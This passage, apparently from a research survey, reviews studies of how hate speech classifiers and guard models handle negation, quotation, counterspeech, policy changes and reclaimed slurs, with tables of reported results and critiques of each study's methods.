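To measure this, the researchers put group names into templates such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___" to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. An unbiased classifier would have the same error rate whichever name filled the blank. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They chose passages that contained the over-represented names and balanced them by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. AUC on the templates rose slightly, from 0.952 to 0.960.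 Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so the gain didn't come from extra data alone. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

A classifier made the same kind of error on news reports. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a widely used encoder, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They then ran it on 12,500 New York Times texts containing words such as "Muslim" and "black". The classifier flagged about 22% of the texts as hate speech, though the researchers assumed they contained none outside quotations. One flagged text was a remark that, for many Africans, the most threatening ethnic hatred is "black against black".

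Their remedy works on the word's own contribution to the score. A program hides the group name, swaps the neighbouring words for plausible alternatives, and records how much the score changes on average. Call this average φ(w) for a word w. Training then minimises

classification error + α × the sum of φ(w)² over the group names in the text,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still use "black" in combination with its neighbours, but it pays a price for reacting to the word whatever the neighbours are. With α at 1, false alarms on the news texts fell to about 10%, while F1 on Gab slipped only from 68 to 67. Deleting the group names from every text cut false alarms just as much, but F1 fell to 63. A classifier that can't see whom a sentence is about misses some of the hate.

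### Negated, quoted and reclaimed words in HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, which tests classifiers by keeping hateful words and changing how they are used. To find out where classifiers fail, they interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research. They then wrote 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless. Each harmless case is a small change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants".

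The researchers tested the December 2020 version of Perspective API, the commercial service SiftNinja, and two BERT classifiers trained on different collections of tweets. They report accuracy, but the table shows the percentage of cases flagged as hateful, calculated from their figures, so that readers can compare hateful and harmless cases directly.

| Type of case | Hateful? | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
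|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred ("I hate [group]") | Yes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate that uses a negation ("[Group] lives do not matter") | Yes | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | No | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to denounce it | No | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Hate denounced without a direct quotation | No | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 |
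| Slur used to express hate | Yes | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |

Among sentences containing a negation, Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful ones and 96.2% of the harmless ones. It was reacting to a group's name near words about death or worth, and its output barely changed with whether the negation made the sentence hateful or harmless. It made slightly fewer mistakes on sentences that quoted or denounced hateful language.

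All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two sets of cases aren't matched word for word, because the reclaimed cases use only five words. Results also varied widely among those five. The first BERT correctly left 89.5% of reclaimed uses of the n-word unflagged, but it flagged every reclaimed use of two slurs for gay men. Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of all three words.

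SiftNinja classified 96.2% of negated hate sentences as non-hateful, but it did the same for 92.1% of openly hateful ones, so it was hardly flagging anything. A test of harmless sentences therefore also needs hateful ones, because a classifier that flags almost nothing will score well on the harmless sentences alone.

Röttger and colleagues point out that the two BERTs and Perspective accepted at least 98% of harmless swearing while catching most hateful swearing. They take this as evidence that the systems can distinguish between uses of the same word. But a system could also get these results by detecting group names, because the hateful examples combine a swear word with a group's name, while a harmless one such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here" names no group.

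These classifiers are now old, but the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested in 2026 still over-flagged the same kind of harmless look-alikes.

### Perspective and the word "not"

In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) tested negation by inserting "not" before the offensive words in real toxic comments from Jigsaw's public test data. This gave them sets of 382 and 418 sentences, and they counted every altered sentence as non-toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's accuracy was 0.003 on both sets, which means it classified about one sentence in each set correctly.

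A comment about climate change scored 0.95 when it ended with "you are an idiot" and 0.80 when it ended with "you are not an idiot". Perspective did respond to the negation, but the accuracy figure does not reflect a drop of this size.

The figure also rests on the assumption that negation makes an insult harmless. The Italian students in Carrus and Panzeri's experiment rated negated slurs and insults as less offensive than the same words in questions, but not as inoffensive. Because "not" was inserted mechanically, a comment with five insults may have only two of them negated, and Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that many highly toxic words remained in some sentences. They also used Perspective to help choose which words to negate. The result is good evidence that Perspective lowers its scores too little when insults are negated, but 0.003 is a poor estimate of how often a sensible reader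 would disagree with it. The paper's web references date from 2022, so the scores may come from an older version of Perspective.

To fix this, the researchers propose splitting a comment into segments and replacing the score s of any offensive segment governed by "not" with 1 − s. The comment's new score is the average of its segments' scores, weighted by their length or by an estimate of how Perspective weights them. The two best versions of this method labelled 82% to 87% of the altered sentences non-toxic.

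But the sets contain no toxic sentences, so a program that called everything non-toxic would score 100%. Much of the drop in toxicity score also comes from averaging. Reversing the negated segment and averaging lowered the climate comment's score to 0.107, while averaging by length without the reversal lowered it to 0.198. This averaging would also lower the score of a real insult in a long comment, which is the dilution problem again.

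### Using and mentioning harmful language

People who argue against a hateful claim usually have to repeat some of it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how classifiers treat this kind of argument, called counterspeech. Their data pair a hateful or false statement with a reply that opposes it. In one pair, the statement calls feminism a divisive force in society, and the reply says that people come to believe this if they read only what feminism's detractors write. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

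The researchers set two tasks. In the first, a language model had to decide whether a text used the harmful language or mentioned it. In the second, a system had to decide whether the text was hate speech, or misinformation. The two kinds of error are misjudging a reply and missing a harmful statement, shown here as percentages:

| System | Question | Replies to hate misjudged | Hate missed | Replies to misinformation misjudged | Misinformation missed |
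|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Use or mention? | 18.0 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Use or mention? | 6.8 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4 | Use or mention? | 20.0 | 4.4 | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Harmful? | 25.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 19.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful? | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4 | Harmful? | 8.9 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Perspective, toxicity | Harmful? | 20.0 | 36.7 | | |
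| Perspective, identity attack | Harmful? | 21.1 | 33.3 | | |
| Perspective, insult | Harmful? | 4.4 | 61.1 | | |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | Harmful? | 17.8 | 26.7 | | |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | Harmful? | 24.4 | 77.8 | | |
| RoBERTa fake news classifier | Harmful? | | | 97.9 | 5.1 |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged 24.4% of the replies and only 22.2% of the hateful statements, so it couldn't separate the two. The fake news classifier flagged nearly everything. GPT-4 did best on the second task, although it labeled about one reply in eleven hateful. The margins of error on the hate speech results are often 7 to 10 percentage points either way, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

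When asked to distinguish use from mention, GPT-4 misjudged a fifth of the replies to hate, but it flagged fewer than a tenth of them as hate speech. It could evidently recognise many replies as harmless without correctly classifying them as mentions. Still, it flagged replies it had mistaken for use more often (15.8%) than those it had recognised as mentions (4.5%). Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the first error causes errors in the second task, but both may instead occur because some replies are hard to interpret.

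The target group also affected the result. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 4.8% of those defending Muslims and 1.2% of those defending women. Among replies to misinformation, words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA" were more common in the replies the models misclassified, while "fake" and "lying" were more common in the replies they classified correctly. The models did better when the writer disagreed bluntly.

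GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of replies to hate that contained quotation marks, compared with 7.2% of those that didn't. Italian readers, by contrast, found direct quotation less offensive than indirect reports. The percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 differs from human readers. Verbatim quotations also tend to contain harsher language, which could explain some of the errors. The misinformation results show the same pattern with somewhat more data (25.0% against 9.8%).

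The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention through its prompt. In the fullest version, they defined both terms, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and asked the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies to hate flagged | Hate caught | Replies to misinformation flagged | Misinformation caught |
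|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Instruction, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The fullest prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms on replies to hate and lowered recall by about two points. No prompt in the comparison used step-by-step reasoning alone, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning itself. Either way, GPT-4 could use the context around the offensive words much better than its first answers suggested, so a test with one prompt can understate a language model's ability.

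Gligorić and colleagues treat counterspeech as harmless by definition. The replies in their data came largely from experts and recruited writers, and people arguing online are often ruder. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, found that counterspeech in Reddit's hate forums was 88% more toxic than other non-hateful posts there. They measured toxicity with Perspective, which tends to give posts higher scores when the writer repeats a statement to oppose it, so the true difference may be smaller. But a reply can reject a hateful claim and still abuse the person who made it, and a platform might reasonably remove that reply for harassment.

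### The same text under different rules

A test can also keep the whole text and change the question. A model could be asked whether the newspaper article quoting the councillor contains explicit wording, whether it endorses the remark, and whether it gives instructions for harming anyone. If the model can apply one criterion at a time, it should answer yes to the first question and no to the other two.

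Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, used three criteria of this kind:

- Explicit wording covers salient offensive expressions, but excuses mild, joking or quoted ones unless they are severe, repeated or dominant.
- Harmful orientation covers texts whose author supports the harm, and excludes quotation, criticism and neutral reporting.
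- Actionable detail covers concrete methods or details that a reader could imitate. Merely asking for a method doesn't count.

Existing test sets have no separate labels for these, so GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels. A text counted as harmful in orientation only if it scored above 3 for both harm-related theme and approval, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. A text scoring 8 for theme, 5 for approval and 4 for neutrality would be labelled safe, because its approval score is only 1 higher than its neutrality score.

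The researchers gave four models the same texts under each criterion separately. The texts came from social media, chatbot conversations and OpenAI's moderation test set. The most revealing cases are those where two criteria require different answers, because a model that ignores the criterion must get at least one wrong. This table shows how often each model got both answers right in such cases, as the lowest and highest result across the four collections of texts:

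| Model | Wording and orientation | Wording and detail | Orientation and detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54–75% | 50–84% | 7–47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–78% | 58–86% | 17–53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28–66% | 30–76% | 6–38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19–54% | 36–65% | 15–31% |

Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time. All four models could often distinguish wording from the other criteria but were bad at distinguishing orientation from detail.

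The models seem to have failed in different ways. On Civil Comments, a collection of public comments, Gemini caught only 25% of the texts with a harmful orientation and got 25% of the orientation-and-detail pairs right. Almost no texts there contained actionable detail, so Gemini was mostly answering "safe" to both questions. GPT-5.2 was similar, catching 33% and getting 29% of the pairs right. Llama caught 62% of the harmful orientations but got only 28% of the pairs right, which suggests that it often answered "unsafe" to both questions. Qwen made both kinds of mistake, catching 52% and getting 31% of the pairs right.

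On the chatbot conversations, GPT-5.2 behaved more like Llama. It caught 73% of harmful orientations but got 17% of the pairs right. Qwen caught 87% and got 15% of the pairs right, while Gemini still missed most of the harmful orientations. One user asked how to kill a person and escape punishment. The question has a harmful orientation but contains no instructions, yet Llama labeled both its orientation and its content unsafe. Llama also labeled a request for a list of piracy sites to avoid as containing actionable detail.

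When the criterion was explicit wording, the models' main mistake was flagging too much. On Civil Comments they flagged 83% to 94% of the texts with explicit wording, but their overall accuracy was only 57% to 63% because they also flagged mild, joking or quoted words that the criterion excludes.

The automatic labels are also imperfect. Five people labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82% of the time for wording, 84% for orientation and 98% for detail. Errors are likely to be more common among texts where the labels for two criteria differ, since one wrong label can create the difference. Such errors could explain part of the low scores, but hardly results of 6% or 7%. All four models predate 2026, and the newest models may do better.

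*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested how changing a whole policy affects moderation decisions. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first decided which of 500 posts to remove without being given any criteria. They then judged the posts under a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation, and a restrictive one, which removes any slur "regardless of intent". Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 51% of its removals and Mistral 73%. Under the restrictive policy, Llama reversed 48% of its decisions to allow a post and Mistral 58%.

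Many of the remaining cases, which the researchers interpret as resistance to the instruction, may be correct answers. According to the paper's table of labels, hate speech should be removed under both policies, and posts that are neither hateful nor offensive should stay up under both. Posts labelled offensive but not hateful are the clearest test of whether the models follow the instruction, because the two policies require different answers for them. Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 67% of its removals of these posts and Mistral reversed 82%. The instruction therefore worked in most cases, but Llama still removed about a third of the posts it had removed before, even though the policy allowed them.

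The same labelling problem affects a finding about fine-tuning (further training on examples). After fine-tuning on the restrictive policy, Llama changed only 21% of its "allow" decisions, down from 48%. The researchers call this paradoxical, but most of the unchanged decisions were about ordinary posts, which the training examples labelled as allowed.

### Guard models that accept a written policy

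Some guard models are built to take a new policy each time, so their verdicts should change when the policy does. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this directly by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow written policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model with half as many parameters, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first.

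All three usually answered "safe" when the researchers deleted the whole policy. DynaGuard therefore needed a policy to flag a text, but an irrelevant one was often enough. Rearranging the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing guard model, but deleting a rule is a simple test that others can repeat.

General models also have trouble with changing rules, especially when the rules become more lenient. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. For example, the rules for shopping reviews ban all insults, while the rules for live chat about video games ban insults about gender but allow most others. The models' judgments became unstable when a rule permitted something they would normally treat as unsafe. Three language models produced the reference labels, and people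 settled the cases where all three disagreed, so the labels may share some of the models' biases.

Developers have responded by training on the same content under different rules. The training data for *SingGuard* (2026) include examples whose correct label changes when the policy changes, so that the model can't succeed by memorising what usually counts as unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs a policy that blocks an image with one that allows it. *CoPE* (2025) reports that a small policy-reading model reached an F1 of 91% on the developers' own hate speech test, against 87% for GPT-4o. High accuracy under one policy doesn't show that the model would change its answer under another.

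Past decisions can help explain a policy, but they can also just make a system stricter or more lenient. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take written rules and earlier cases and return a probability or a choice. They kept the answer options fixed while adding the earlier cases, because a shorter list of options would itself make the task easier. Jev generally got better at choosing the right rule and at separating harmful from harmless posts. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at separating harmful from harmless ones. A frame that lowers the scores of a slur and a neutral word equally has the same effect.

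A model can also treat the slur itself as the harm because it is faithfully following a policy that defines harm that way. Chance and Chang point out that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur seems to fall under both clauses. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) addresses this kind of gap by having a language model write a more detailed guide to interpreting the official policy. The guide for one hate speech collection includes exceptions for people describing themselves and for replies that condemn bigotry, which are not in the official policy.

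### What short constructed sentences leave out

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and come with no information about the speaker, audience or earlier conversation. "No [group] deserves to die" is harmless on its own, but someone could post it sarcastically under a news story about a massacre. The tests can't measure whether a system would distinguish between these uses.

The sentences are also unusually clear. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about whether it is hateful, and they dropped cases where fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. These choices make errors easy to interpret, since almost nobody would defend the system's answer, but they also exclude the disputed cases that take up much of a moderator's time, including denials that reject a claim but repeat the slur.

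Before the final checks, 460 templates supplied 3,495 of HateCheck's 3,901 cases. A system that misclassifies one phrase may therefore fail seven times, once for each group, so HateCheck has many fewer independent tests than sentences. About two-thirds of the cases are hateful, a far higher share than on any ordinary platform, so operators can't use the results to estimate what share of their flagged posts would be false alarms.

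Failing a test is more informative than passing it because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so a later model may have been trained on its sentences or close copies of them. Such a model could leave "No [group] deserves to die" unflagged and still flag a denial phrased in a way that the templates don't cover.

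Some test cases can't be translated directly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. To test reclaimed use in another language, researchers have to start from the words its speakers have reclaimed.

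## Slurs used by the people they target

The friend who shares the councillor's sentence as a joke types the same words as the man who posts it in earnest. The tests in the previous section change the words around a slur, but here there are no surrounding words to change. The two messages can differ only in who is speaking and to whom.

Newer models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck in September 2026. Each scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which averages a system's accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. Reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, accounted for most of the apparent difference between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless sentences. Only 81 of HateCheck's 3,728 cases use reclaimed slurs, so a model could wrongly flag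 all 81 and still score about 0.96.

### How members of the targeted groups read the same posts

The HateCheck team decided which uses counted as reclaimed and kept only the clear ones. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked members of the targeted groups about less clear examples. Their IYKYK corpus (short for "if you know, you know") has 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). Almost half come from Twitter and most of the rest from existing hate speech collections.

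Twenty-one people annotated the posts, with at least five people per post, and each worked on a word that their own community has reclaimed. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so they knew more about AI than most social media users. They saw only the text of each post, and the main questions were these:

- If the author belongs to the group, does the slur express pride, camaraderie or neither?
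- Without assuming anything about the author, is the use derogatory?
- Who is the target, and what is the context (a quotation, sarcasm, a discussion of the word)?
- Should a moderation model report the post as hate speech if the author belongs to the group? What if the author doesn't?

The annotators disagreed about nearly everything. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that allows more than two annotators. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high.

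| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride, camaraderie or neither | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report if the author is in the group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report if the author is outside it | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Merging pride and camaraderie into a single "reclaimed" answer barely improved agreement. Alpha was then 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word, and the annotators were unanimous on only 11% to 13% of posts. The −0.06 in the last row may overstate the disagreement, because alpha can fall to around zero when almost everyone gives the same answer, and most annotators probably wanted to report outsiders who used the n-word.

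Some disagreements came from differences in what annotators knew. One thought a tweet about women who want "a lemonade moment" was about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from different ideas about who owns a word. In a follow-up interview, a trans annotator described the f-word as one that cisgender gay men had reclaimed, which made the annotator an outsider to it. Another interviewee said that the n-word is a stronger sign of malice when it ends in "-er" than in "-a".

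Each slur had few annotators, and they received no training, so the exact figures are unreliable. The figures still show that members of a group don't always agree about its slurs.

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's "identity attack" scores. For each post, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report it. These are the average differences:

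| Slur | If the author is outside the group | If the author is in it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| b-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| f-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Perspective never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40. Its scores were close to the annotators' judgments for outsiders but far too high for Black authors. One post used the n-word to mean roughly "guy" and said only that he had "doubled down". Its Perspective score was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report a Black author for writing it.

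### Nine systems on the same posts

Chance and Chang ran Perspective and eight newer systems on the IYKYK posts. To see whether training a model for moderation helps, they paired each of four moderation systems with a related general model: OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4o, LlamaGuard 3 with Llama 3, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and WildGuard with a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations, which they call WildChat. For each post, they used the annotators' majority verdict on whether the slur was reclaimed as the correct answer.

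Specialised training made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs scored nearly the same. No system agreed well with the annotators. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, while almost every system had a negative kappa for the n-word, where Llama 3 had the highest at only 0.04.

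The moderation systems made different kinds of mistakes:

- WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.
- LlamaGuard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word, and it put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same hazard category, hate.
- OpenAI's service gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for harassment and hate, but gave many derogatory b-word posts a hate score near zero.

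A program that always answers "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 0.59. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service did better, and only when a longer prompt explained what reclaimed use is.

These results are poor, but the task was also hard for the annotators. When judging whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, they agreed with one another no better than chance, so their majority verdict is a weak standard for scoring the systems. Another annotator from the same pool might have matched it no better than the systems did. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, both among the annotators and between the systems and the majority verdict.

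The systems' task also differed slightly from that of the annotators, who had to assume that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt didn't mention the author, so a general model that treated the author as an outsider could reasonably answer "derogatory" and be marked wrong. Three of the moderation systems didn't receive the question, so Chance and Chang had to count these systems' "unsafe" flags as "derogatory". The annotators' disagreement affects WildGuard's result less, because WildGuard flagged almost everything and would have flagged the reclaimed posts however the annotators had sorted them.

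### What a definition of reclaimed use changes

Chance and Chang then tested whether adding instructions, which they call steering, could improve the verdicts. The longer prompt defined "reclaimed" as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity and "derogatory" as disparaging. It also told the model to assume the author was a member of the group. ShieldGemma takes a policy instead of a question, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the hate speech policy. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard had no place for such instructions in this test.

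Steering raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service, and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its scores suggest this happened because the new sentence made it less likely to rate either kind of post as a violation, rather than because it had learned to recognise reclaimed use. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

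Suppose a reclaimed post and a derogatory post both score 0.55, and the extra sentence lowers both to 0.45. Both now fall below ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5, so it correctly stops flagging the reclaimed post but misses the derogatory one. Most IYKYK posts are reclaimed, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so lowering every score removes more errors than it adds. An operator could get a similar effect by raising the threshold.

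On average, scores fell more for reclaimed posts, so the sentence may have helped ShieldGemma separate the two kinds a little. For the n-word, where F1 rose by 0.29, scores fell only slightly more for reclaimed posts (0.15) than for derogatory ones (0.13). For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts. Even the improved F1 of 0.64 is lower than the 0.74 that a program would get by always answering "reclaimed".

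Among the general models, Gemma 2 benefited most reliably. For all three slurs, more than half of the labels it changed became correct, whereas most of Llama 3's and WildChat's changes were for the worse. The definitions affected the models' explanations more clearly than their labels, and the models repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever label they gave. For example, "reclamatory", a word in the longer prompt, wasn't a characteristic term in any of the earlier explanations, but with that prompt it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word was *derogatory*.

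The longer prompt added both definitions and an assumption about the author, so we can't tell which of them helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2. The assumption, which the annotators had also been given, might have been enough on its own.

### Telling a model who wrote the post

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effect of the author's identity separately. Their models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the later audit does not include an equivalent comparison.

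One study made 109 templates from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each template came from a tweet in which a slur was potentially harmless but which Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. Eight different slurs were put into the templates, and six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results, with two annotators judging each sentence. They rated 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author didn't.

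Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which applied most of the criteria for harm, including using a slur "in a pejorative way", only to authors outside the group. A shared definition may also explain why these annotators, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders, agreed far more than IYKYK's did.

The researchers gave three language models the same definition of harm with three prompts. The first said nothing about the author, the second stated whether the author belonged to the group, and the third added four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows F1 with "harmful" as the target:

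| Model | Author | No identity | Identity stated | Identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | In the group | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | Outside it | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | In the group | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | Outside it | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | In the group | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | Outside it | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Stating the author's identity improved GPT-3.5's results for both in-group authors and outsiders, but improved LLaMA 2's only for outsiders. Adding worked examples then made GPT-3.5 less likely to flag posts by either group, and the share of outsiders' harmful posts it caught fell from 80% to 53%. ShieldGemma's scores similarly fell for both kinds of post. LLaMA 2 is better evidence that a model can use the author's identity, because the examples improved its results for in-group authors without worsening them for outsiders.

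Dorn and colleagues stress that the models did worst on 464 sentences whose wording implied an in-group author, for example by calling the group "us". No model scored an F1 above 0.24 on them. But the recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of these sentences were harmful. With so few, even a modest number of false alarms pulls F1 down. The published figures imply that LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless sentences with the first prompt. With the worked examples it flagged about 15%, which is a large improvement but still a lot of harmless speech.

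The study also found that the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores with the first prompt, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings. The models relied less on the particular slur as the prompt gave them more context.

More recent models react strongly to a stated identity, but not always for good reasons. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write jokes by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. GPT-4o refused 43.8 percentage points more often when a White speaker was joking about a Black person than the other way round. In a second test, the models judged the intention behind ready-made jokes. Even when a joke mentioned no group, all five judged the intention more malicious when a White person told the joke to a Black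 person than the other way round.

These were jokes, not slurs, but they show that an identity label can work like a keyword. Kim and colleagues start from the principle that changing only a person's identity shouldn't change a model's output, while Dorn and colleagues criticize models for not changing their output when the author's identity changes. Both criticisms can be fair, because belonging to a group can change how a speaker is using a slur for that group, but it has no obvious bearing on a joke that mentions no group.

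### The same sense of a word can be hateful or harmless

*Hateful Word in Context Classification* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2024) looks beyond slurs and examines whether a word's dictionary definition is enough to tell if it is hateful. Forty-eight people rated words in about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, with three ratings per sentence. The resulting dataset, HateWiC, covers 1,888 word senses, of which 319 were hateful in some sentences and harmless in others. "Carrot cruncher", a British term for someone from the countryside, was harmless when writers applied it to themselves and strongly hateful when they directed it at someone else.

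The researchers trained classifiers on different information about each word. One that used only the dictionary definition was right 91% of the time for senses that were consistently hateful or harmless, but only 44% of the time for senses whose ratings varied between sentences. One that used activations for the word in its sentence was right 82% of the time for the consistent senses and 55% for the varying ones. These were small encoder models and are now dated, but a newer model given only the definition would have the same problem with the varying senses, because the definition is the same in every sentence and can't explain why the ratings differ.

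Ratings also varied with the reader's identity. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the second classifier predicted that person's rating more accurately if it was given their age, gender and ethnicity (49%, up from 40%). Readers who knew everything about a speaker would therefore still have some disagreement about how hateful the words are.

### Looking for the speaker in the post and the biography

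In 2026, 19 teams competed in MultiPRIDE to detect reclaimed uses of terms for LGBTQ+ people, all working on the same posts. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts containing these terms in Italian, Spanish and English (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way. Teams could use the text alone or, for Italian and Spanish posts, add the author's profile bio. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts.

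| Language | Posts reclaimed | Annotators' alpha | Best score, text only | Best score with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 | Not available |

Some of the success in identifying reclaimed slurs from the text of Italian posts came from shortcuts. The word "trans" appeared 456 times in the Italian test posts, and 451 of those uses were in posts with no reclaimed slur. A variant spelling of one slur for gay men appeared only in posts that reclaimed it. In Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, a simple classifier that counted words and strings of letters did well on the Italian posts. The organisers had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which made reclaimed uses easier to recognise.

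"Trans" isn't normally a slur, so many of the posts labelled "not reclaimed" may have been neutral. The task was therefore often easier than distinguishing an affectionate slur from a hostile one. Reclaimed posts were still harder for some systems to identify. *UniBO-FICLIT at MultiPRIDE* (Casazza, 2026) reports that an Italian system reliably recognised posts without reclaimed language but had more trouble finding those with it.

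Adding the biographies lowered the score in 15 of the 24 systems where Ferrando and colleagues could make the comparison, including their own baselines. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. They had expected the biographies to help, because reclaimed use depends so much on the writer. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't indicate the author's relationship to the slur and only give the model more text to process.

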